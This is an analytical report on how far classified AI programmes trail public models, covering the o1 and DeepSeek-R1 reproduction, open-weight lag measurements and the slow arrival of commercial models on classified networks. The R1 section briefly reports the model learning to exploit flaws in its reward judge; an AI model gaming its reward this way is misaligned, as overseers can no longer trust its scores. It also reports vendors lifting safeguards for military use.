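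Civilian health records suggest what large private collections of this kind can do. In 2025 the medical software company Epic, with Microsoft and Yale researchers, reported training models on 115 billion medical events, such as diagnoses, laboratory results and prescriptions, from 118 million patients. The models learned to predict the next event in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts the next word. On 78 tasks they generally equalled or beat the researchers' task-specific models, and they improved with more data and computing power. No public data set of comparable size exists, so outside researchers could not have trained such a model.

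More data still doesn't guarantee a good result. Most recordings have no labels, and careful transcription is expensive, as GCHQ found. Pre-training can use unlabelled data, but SARATR-X was pre-trained and still failed on radar images with new surroundings. If all of an agency's images come from a few sensors over a few regions, a larger set may just have the same gaps. The Pentagon's decision to begin with commercial satellite images is therefore sensible, because engineers can compare the results with public models before risking secret data.

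An agency also has to be able to use the data it collects. Greg Ryckman of the Defense Intelligence Agency said at a 2026 conference that valuable intelligence sits in disconnected systems and that analytical tools often do not work together. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data* reports his remarks and officials' concern that the military is collecting data faster than it can turn it into intelligence.

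### Data that secrecy keeps from the secret side

The Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, blamed part of this problem on outdated classification procedures in a memo of 5 October 2026. He wrote that they lead to wrong classifications and slow down innovation by "trapping vital data in stovepipes", as quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. A stovepipe is a system whose contents don't reach people in other parts of the organization. The NSA's difficulty in releasing intercepts to GCHQ was the same obstacle, but between allies rather than inside one department.

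Hundreds of officials have the authority to classify information, and many of them use old software, according to an Air Force notice to industry described in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The notice reports high error rates and frequent over-classification. The department also has a backlog of roughly 140 million pages on paper. At an assumed 500 tokens a page, that would be 70 billion tokens, about as much text as 64 years of diplomatic cables. No model can train on or retrieve these pages until someone scans them and decides who may read them.

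Feinberg had a reason to describe the problem in strong terms, since he was ordering a remedy, but the Defense Science Board had made the same complaint about over-classification in 1970. The memo gave the Air Force 180 days, until early April 2027, to run a small-scale trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools it has developed. If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the department's single reference for all original classification decisions, according to The Vanguard USA. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported on 24 November that a rollout was under way.

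Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that the memo was right about over-classification and that most of the information is probably not very sensitive. He also warned that automated tools could make mistakes faster, and that an adversary can sometimes work out a secret by combining many harmless documents. A model trained on the whole collection would combine such documents by design, so its owners might have to classify it more highly than any single one of them. That would keep it from many of the analysts it was meant to help.

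## From o1 to DeepSeek-R1: a secret method and its public reproduction

Other researchers may work out a secret training method for themselves, but they can't get secret data unless somebody leaks it. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept most of the training method proprietary. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores, and a paper on how it had trained the model.

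### What OpenAI gave away

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the method only in outline. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. The announcement doesn't give the algorithm, the practice problems, the scoring method or the model's size. Two charts show accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rising steadily with more computation in training and more time spent on each problem. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, citing "competitive advantage", user experience and a wish to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning.

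Outsiders still learned a good deal from the announcement. *o1 a technical primer* concludes from it that o1 used no separate search program and had learned through reinforcement learning to search within its own chain of thought. Rivals also learned that the approach worked, which may have mattered more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has succeeded, others know that the effort is worthwhile. The article also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months using little public information.

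OpenAI probably had the method well before it announced o1. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q* that could solve school mathematics problems, and later press reports identified it as a forerunner of o1. If so, the method stayed secret for about 14 months before DeepSeek-R1 was published, and only the last four came after OpenAI's announcement, which a classified programme would not have had to make.

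### How R1 learned to reason

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, starting from V3-Base, which DeepSeek had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Each training step went as follows:

1. The model received 32 questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a numerical solution, and wrote 16 answers to each.
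2. A program scored every answer by fixed rules. It compared a mathematical result with the known solution and ran computer code against test cases. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
3. The program compared each answer with the other 15 to the same question. An answer's advantage, *A*, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
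4. The training algorithm changed the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the format reward. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7, and each wrong one (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.9, so a rare success on a hard problem has a strong effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

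The fourth step includes two brakes. For each answer, the algorithm tries to maximize

min[*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*] − *βD*.

Here *ρ* is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps *ρ* between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*, so that no single answer changes the model too much. *D* measures how much the model differs from an earlier copy of itself, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

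DeepSeek calls this algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). PPO, the older method it simplifies, usually needs a second model of about the same size to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's own test on a small model, PPO did nearly as well after careful tuning, so these savings were the main gain.

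Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then collected good answers from the resulting model, fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and safety.

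That last round used a model to judge helpfulness, because no fixed rule can score an essay. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that this was feasible only after earlier stages had made R1's reasoning solid. DeepSeek restricted these rewards to the final 400 steps. When it used them for longer, the judge's scores kept rising while R1 got worse at programming problems, because R1 had learned to exploit flaws in the judge.

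### How close R1 came

The table compares R1 with o1 as OpenAI first announced it and with the December 2024 version of o1. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces ratings, which work like chess ratings.

| Test | o1, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 74.4 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
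| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 1,673 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | not given | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider (editing code in several languages) | not given | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | not given | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 was level with o1 on mathematics and programming contests, slightly behind on science and far behind on factual knowledge. Its lead on AIME is too small to be meaningful, since one of the thirty problems is worth more than three points. Guo and colleagues took o1's December figures from OpenAI's reports because they could not easily use o1 from mainland China. They also acknowledge that the training data may have included rephrased versions of older test questions. R1-Zero had scored 75.8 on GPQA, as high as o1, so the training that made R1's output readable may have lowered its GPQA score by a few points.

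R1 was further behind on other tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1 did not fully catch up on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts R1 12.1 points behind on a combined score of several benchmarks. It reports that an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek therefore reproduced the method in about four months but took up to twice as long to match OpenAI's results.

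A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, after eight reviewers had examined it. *Nature* called R1 the first major language model to go through peer review. The revision gives more detail on the training data and safety tests, and puts the cost of the reinforcement learning at $294,000. This figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and the pre-training of V3, for which DeepSeek had earlier reported about $5.6 million, so the method was cheap only for a laboratory that already had a strong model.

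DeepSeek did not release its training data, and other laboratories found its results harder to reproduce than the paper suggested. In March 2025 Qiying Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied plain GRPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and scored 30 percent on AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47 percent with the same model. They reached 50 percent after adding several techniques of their own, which they published with their code and data. That month Zichen Liu and colleagues found that GRPO's formula was biased towards long answers, especially incorrect ones, and proposed a correction. Outsiders had therefore found and fixed a flaw in the method within two months of R1's release. They could not have done the same for o1, because OpenAI kept its method secret.

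### Where the ingredients came from

| Ingredient of R1 | Published by | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the network design behind most language models | Google | 2017 |
| PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies | OpenAI | 2017 |
| Prompting a model to reason in steps | Google | 2022 |
| Training a model on its own correct solutions | Stanford University and Google | 2022 |
| GRPO | DeepSeek, with Tsinghua and Peking universities | February 2024 |

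DeepSeek had published its algorithm seven months before OpenAI announced o1. It generated R1's practice answers with vLLM, free software that began at the University of California, Berkeley. In January 2025, DeepSeek contributed the engineering and showed that simple rewards worked on a very large model without human examples of reasoning. The paper also reports that DeepSeek tried scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of partial solutions, but succeeded with neither at scale. Many outsiders had suspected that these two approaches lay behind o1.

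Less is known about the methods behind o1. OpenAI presumably used the transformer and an algorithm related to PPO, and in 2023 it had published a paper on scoring each step of a mathematical solution. Cloutier and colleagues cite that paper and the hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing programs, as signs that OpenAI was working on reasoning. OpenAI probably kept secret how it combined its methods, which practice problems it used, and that the approach worked at scale.

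Other groups were already close to the same method. In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published Tülu 3, which it had trained partly by rewarding answers that a program verified as correct. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a similar method for its Kimi k1.5 model on the day R1 came out. With so many laboratories working from the same literature, the method would probably have become public soon even without DeepSeek.

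### New ideas and computing power

A company working in secret made the advance, but it built on published research, most of which had come from other companies or from its own more open years. In 2023 Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* that industry's share of the largest AI models had grown from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. Epoch AI finds that many of the most notable innovations, including modern language models and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which have the most computing power. They can also pay more for talent and run more experiments, which take up most of the computing budget at AI companies. Epoch AI's evidence on innovations is a list of examples, not a count, but it is consistent with the figures on model size.

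In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, but that growth in computation accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the overall improvement. A 2026 study of 809 models by Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT found that differences in training computation explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance at the frontier, and that proprietary techniques mattered more for smaller models. These findings help to explain how DeepSeek got so close to o1 with about a tenth of the training computation, on Epoch's speculative estimate, but they do not suggest that it could have overtaken OpenAI with so little.

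Published ideas still matter despite these percentages, because computing power is only as useful as the methods that exploit it. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues, also at MIT, traced most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to the change from older networks to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with computation, so companies with the most chips gained most from a paper that anyone could read. A classified programme with good ideas but few chips would gain less from those ideas.

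### How far behind open-weight models are

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 points out that a lag in months normally measures how long ago the frontier was at the laggard's current level, not how long the laggard will take to reach today's frontier.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind proprietary ones on each day from January to late May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best proprietary model was not significantly better on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The average lag was four months, or 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The test is lenient towards open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of statistical resamplings. When Epoch required the open-weight model's actual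 score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports tests of two Chinese models' ability to attack computer systems. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best proprietary models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier. AISI considers the simulation weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

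| Measured by | Period or models | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | general capability (ECI) | 3 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | general capability (ECI) | 4 |
| AISI | open-weight models of January to September 2025 | cyber attack skills | 6–10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | cyber attack skills | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | cyber skills | 6–7 |

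A small lag in months can mean a large difference in ability if the frontier has just jumped. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat proprietary models' big advances of April 2026. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), thought GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly weaker than the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's newer model and found much the same, although it did better than GLM-5.2. General scores show the same pattern. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a proprietary model 3.4 months older, while the best proprietary model scored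 60.

The true lag may be longer than Epoch's figure. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimize more aggressively for the public tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because testers ran open-weight models on outside companies' servers, where the models sometimes perform worse. The newsletter Interconnects also suggests that a leading index represents the frontier poorly, and describes open-weight models as in "perpetual catch-up".

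### What distillation contributes

R1 also shows how much a laboratory can gain by training a model on another model's outputs. DeepSeek fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 samples, produced mostly with its own larger models, and it scored 72.6 percent on AIME, compared with only 47 percent when the same model was trained directly with reinforcement learning. Smaller models benefit less, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9 percent after the same fine-tuning.

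OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Guo and colleagues write that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek did not intentionally add such answers in the final phase of pre-training. Outsiders can't check this without the training data. However, OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it, and other groups have since obtained similar behaviour by reinforcement learning.

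The accusations grew more specific in February 2026, when Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. Critics replied that Anthropic had itself trained on other people's work without permission. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, though its own conduct doesn't affect whether the accusation is true. Anthropic competes with these companies and has not published the underlying records, so its figures remain unconfirmed. Google has made similar complaints. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts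 to work out how it reasons.

If Anthropic's numbers are right, distillation could have helped some of these companies much more than others. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would total little more than a billion tokens. Anthropic did not name Z.ai, whose GLM models led the open-weight field for part of 2026, though Z.ai may have used distillation too.

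Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation lets a laboratory reach nearly the same broad ability with several times less computation, which is not enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage in computation. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, and they still need their own reinforcement learning to reason well in new settings. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be one reason Kimi K3 is weak at cyber attacks. That would make sense if safeguards had stopped its teacher models from answering questions about them.

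### Companies publish less, but the lag has not clearly grown

OpenAI had begun to withhold technical details before o1. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data, training compute and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing interviews with current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. One researcher said he could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

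The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall is due to changes the researchers made to the criteria and the list of companies between 2024 and 2025, but Meta, which they scored in both years, dropped from 60 to 31. The index also covers labour practices, how customers use a model, and other matters that have little to do with whether a rival could reproduce it.

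Most of the evidence suggests that open-weight models have moved closer to the frontier as companies have published less. If published methods were what kept these models close, the lag should have grown. In November 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch put the lag at about a year. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that it narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from early 2023, until July 2024, but took only five to six months to match the first models built for long independent tasks. They chose the benchmarks for each period partly by taste, but the change is too large for that to explain all of it. The main evidence that the lag has grown is the rise in Epoch's estimates from three months to four, which is small given how uncertain those estimates are.

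The prediction may have failed so far partly because publication has moved to other companies as well as declined. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish detailed accounts of their methods and learn from one another. After R1, Baidu gave up its commitment to proprietary models and released the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example. Distillation and the movement of staff between companies also spread unpublished methods. A six-month delay in publication, like the one reported at DeepMind, may matter little, because rivals could have reproduced the result by the time the paper appears. This openness could also decline. Alibaba has kept some of its newest Qwen models proprietary, and Meta, which once argued for open models, has released its Muse Spark model only as a service.

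All these lags are measured from the day a company releases a model, so they wouldn't reveal a growing delay between finishing a model and releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues give two examples of this delay. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, 218 days after training ended. Anthropic at first withheld Mythos. Cloutier and colleagues assume that its training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Fable, the public counterpart. Two models can't establish a trend, but these examples don't suggest that companies are holding models back longer than they did in 2023.

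## Commercial models on classified networks, 2024 to 2026

Developers of open-weight models need months to match a new frontier model. An intelligence agency can buy the model instead, but getting it onto a classified network also takes months. This adoption lag is the most direct evidence of how American classified programmes compare with public ones today, because companies and officials have announced several of the dates.

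### When the models arrived

GPT-4 is the first known case. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported that Microsoft had put a model based on GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud that only the US government could reach. It went live on 2 May 2024, almost 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public. About 10,000 people could in theory use it, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit the service. *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*, a July 2025 Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, reported that Microsoft said in January 2025 that 26 of its cloud products were authorized for use in spy agencies. If the GPT-4 service was one of them, the lag from public release to authorized use was about 22 months.

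In November 2024 Anthropic, Amazon and the software contractor Palantir announced that they were offering Claude 3 and 3.5 models to defence and intelligence agencies, in a Palantir system accredited for secret data. By then Claude 3 had been public for eight months and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for four and a half. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, and said that agencies were already using it at the highest level. Neither the date they started using it nor the release date of the underlying model is public, so outsiders can't calculate the lag between the two.

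In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the Energy Department's nuclear-weapons laboratories, announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, which it planned to move to a classified network. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes how OpenAI brought the model's parameters to the laboratory in May, in locked metal briefcases and under armed guard. On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 on the classified network. The laboratory called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier.

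In February 2026 Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were in open conflict because Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's models.

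On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, as the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) points out. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for data up to secret, and Impact Level 7, for highly restricted data. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear when the models would arrive.

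Some replacement models had arrived by the summer. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent also quotes him as saying that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence and operations, had switched "months ago". Its users now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael did not say which versions, so it is unknown how far they lagged behind the public ones.

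| Model | Public release | On a classified system | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Microsoft's air-gapped cloud | 14 March 2023 | 2 May 2024, before accreditation | 13.6 months |
| Claude 3, Palantir | 4 March 2024 | by 7 November 2024 | at most 8.1 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Palantir | 20 June 2024 | by 7 November 2024 | at most 4.6 months |
| Claude Gov | underlying model not known | by June 2025 | unknown |
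| o3, Los Alamos | 16 April 2025 | by 28 August 2025 | at most 4.4 months |
| ChatGPT and Grok, Maven | versions not known | by summer 2026 | unknown |

The lags between public release and delivery to classified networks that outsiders can calculate have shortened from over a year to less than five months. But there are few of them, and companies have more reason to announce a quick delivery than a slow one. An announcement is also a poor guide to when a model will be usable. According to Defense One (2026), Hegseth said in January 2026 that Pentagon networks, including classified ones, would get Grok, but a month later Claude was still the only commercial model on the classified networks.

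### What the delay costs

A delay of a given length leaves agencies further behind when public models are improving quickly. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. When Microsoft's service went live on 2 May 2024, the best public model was GPT-4 Turbo, with 127.6, and eleven days later OpenAI released GPT-4o, with 128.8. A delay of almost 14 months had therefore left the agencies only 2 or 3 points behind. That is close to the index's margin of error, since even its estimate for o3 has a 90 percent interval about 3 points wide. The gap may have been smaller, because Manson says only that the agencies' model was based on GPT-4, which could mean GPT-4 Turbo.

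They were lucky in their timing. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for much more than three months. By Epoch AI's measurement, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An analysis in which Epoch AI starts from April 2024 gives about 15. At that pace the same delay would cost

13.6 / 12 × 14 ≈ 16 points, or 13.6 / 12 × 15 ≈ 17 points,

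which is about twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that since February 2024 the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks, so a model arriving after 13.6 months could be eight leaders out of date.

By the same calculation, the delay at Los Alamos would mean a gap of about 5 points on the day the model arrives. The gap then grows until the agency installs a newer model. If a model arrives 4.4 months after its release and stays in use for a year, the agency ends up 19 to 20 points behind. How often an agency replaces its models may therefore matter more than how quickly it gets the first one.

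In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered its AI office to have vendors' latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. A 30-day lag would mean a capability gap of little more than one point. No public evidence shows that the department has met the target on a classified network.

### Why it takes months

Before a system can run on a government network, an official has to accept the risk in writing by granting what the Pentagon calls an authority to operate. Other agencies may not accept that approval, so a company may have to go through the process several times. The January strategy lists these authorizations among the "blockers" to remove, along with testing, contracting and hiring. It set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by law.

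The obstacles evidently remained. On 27 October Michael ordered a study of commercial AI on classified networks, and MeriTalk's account of the order in effect lists the causes of the lag. The advisers are to examine how vendors get authorization, network access and accounts, and whether one approval could serve several departments and intelligence agencies. They will also consider what buildings, computers and network connections vendors need, and whether the department's purchasing and accounting rules suit commercial services. The study may take twelve months from late November, whereas nine months before ordering it the department had demanded new models within 30 days. Michael also wants to reorganize the department's software offices, which gives him a reason to stress how badly the present arrangements work.

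Security checks can take months even for unclassified work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its three million staff, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said other models would soon follow. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but it arrived on 31 August, together with Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, mentions months of security testing. Both models had cleared only Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data.

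Hardware also contributes to the delay. Queries from an air-gapped network can't reach a company's usual data centre, so the model has to run on machines inside the network. Microsoft spent 18 months on its system, including overhauling an existing supercomputer in Iowa. It must have started around November 2022, about four months before OpenAI released GPT-4, so a late start doesn't explain the delay. A second model on such a system should take less time, since the machines are already there.

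Delivering o3 to Los Alamos was quick. The laboratory had signed its agreement with OpenAI before the model was released, and the parameters arrived in briefcases between two and six weeks after the release. Most of the remaining delay came while the laboratory's Venado supercomputer was still doing unclassified science. Moving Venado to the secure network cut off a number of those projects, so the laboratory had to weigh the needs of one group of users against those of another. It is getting two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

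Contract terms can also delay a model for months. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026, OpenAI told Axios that classified work "would require us to agree to a new or modified agreement". OpenAI announced such an agreement at the end of that month, right after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and the Pentagon presented its agreements with all eight companies in May. Contract terms can also lead to a model's removal. Federal News Network reported that people across the government widely regarded Anthropic's tools as better than its competitors', and that military users were slow to give them up. Michael says that Maven's users like the newer ChatGPT "a lot better", but he led the break with Anthropic, and nobody has published a test of the old and new systems. Some classified users may have switched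 to a weaker model for non-technical reasons.

The legal position is unsettled. In late August 2026, a federal district judge ruled that the Pentagon's action against Anthropic was "illegal and baseless", while a separate case was before the appeals court in Washington. Michael said in September that the designation still stood.

Agencies cause some of the delay themselves. According to the Economist article, many want to build their own "wrappers" (software around a company's chatbot), which often leaves them far behind the latest public models. A wrapper can add access rules or a link to the agency's files, but each new model then has to work with it. The January strategy is meant to prevent this by requiring AI systems to have standard interfaces, so that an office can replace one component without the original contractor's help.

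Some of the delay is deliberate. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reports John Beieler, head of AI at the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, as saying that he did not want to deploy a model quickly and discover an unexpected effect two or three years later. Richard Carter of Britain's Alan Turing Institute told The Economist that GCHQ's engineers are "naturally quite sceptical about new technology". An agency that waits for a model's faults to become public loses capability but may avoid some mistakes. Hegseth's strategy puts the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment".

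### How government versions differ

Public models may refuse to work with documents that carry classified markings because of their general safety training. Anthropic adjusted Claude Gov to accept these documents, and says it also has "enhanced proficiency" in languages and dialects that matter to national-security customers. Both changes come from fine-tuning, and no published scores measure the improvement. Better proficiency in an uncommon dialect is a narrow gain in capability, whereas accepting classified documents is a change in safeguards.

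The other companies have made similar concessions. Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. The January strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses. Some limits remain in the contracts. *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its agreements forbid mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These terms bind the customer but don't make the model refuse forbidden requests. People close to the companies disagree about how well a company can check compliance. One told Axios that Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's use of Claude to know that its policy was followed, and another doubted it.

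In other respects the government gets less than the public does. Microsoft's air-gapped GPT-4 could read files but could not learn from them or search the internet, which kept secret information out of the model. ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil, started with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, and the Pentagon said more features would follow.

A memorandum on AI in national security that Trump signed in June 2026 could affect how quickly vendors update their models. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), companies need prior approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. This stops a supplier from switching off a model in a dispute. If officials also apply the rule to routine updates, it will add another approval to the process that the Pentagon is trying to shorten.

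A classified user today may therefore have an older model than the public does, with fewer refusals and fewer features. Classified users would have the newer models if companies gave them to agencies before public release, which companies have begun to do in some cases.

### What insiders say

People who work with these systems mostly describe themselves as behind. In December 2025 Michael said of the companies' progress that "we're just catching up to that" (Vincent, 2025, *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale*). He was recruiting to "rebuild talent" in the AI office after many of its senior leaders and technical staff had left. The next month he said that the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential" (GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). A new official has an obvious interest in blaming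 his predecessors, but in September he also admitted that the Pentagon had relied on a single model for its classified work, an error he had less reason to invent.

Government scientists at Los Alamos used to lead the world in computing, but Aric Hagberg of the laboratory's computational sciences division told Vox that "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". He thought this was the first time it had happened on such a scale. A British source was more positive but did not claim leadership either, telling The Economist that the intelligence agencies had tried to be "very, very fast followers of the frontier models" and that everyone in them had access to a language model at top-secret level.

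Katrina Mulligan, a former intelligence official who manages OpenAI's national-security partnerships, said that adoption "probably isn't where we want it to be yet", though she has a commercial interest in speeding it up. The same article quotes an insider who called the NSA a pocket of excellence, which fits the agency's long experience with speech recognition. If the insider is right, the Pentagon's troubles are weak evidence about the NSA.

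An unnamed official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent in September 2026 that 20 minances there produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and it concerns GenAI.mil, which is unclassified, so it can't be used to measure the gap on classified networks. The official blamed missing connections more than a weak model, complaining that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox, be called from other software or let users build agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps). The last complaint can't apply to everyone, because a photograph with the article shows GenAI.mil staff teaching sailors to build agents in July. The comparison does suggest that two people with equally capable models can get very different amounts of work done.

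### The claim of a secret model generations ahead

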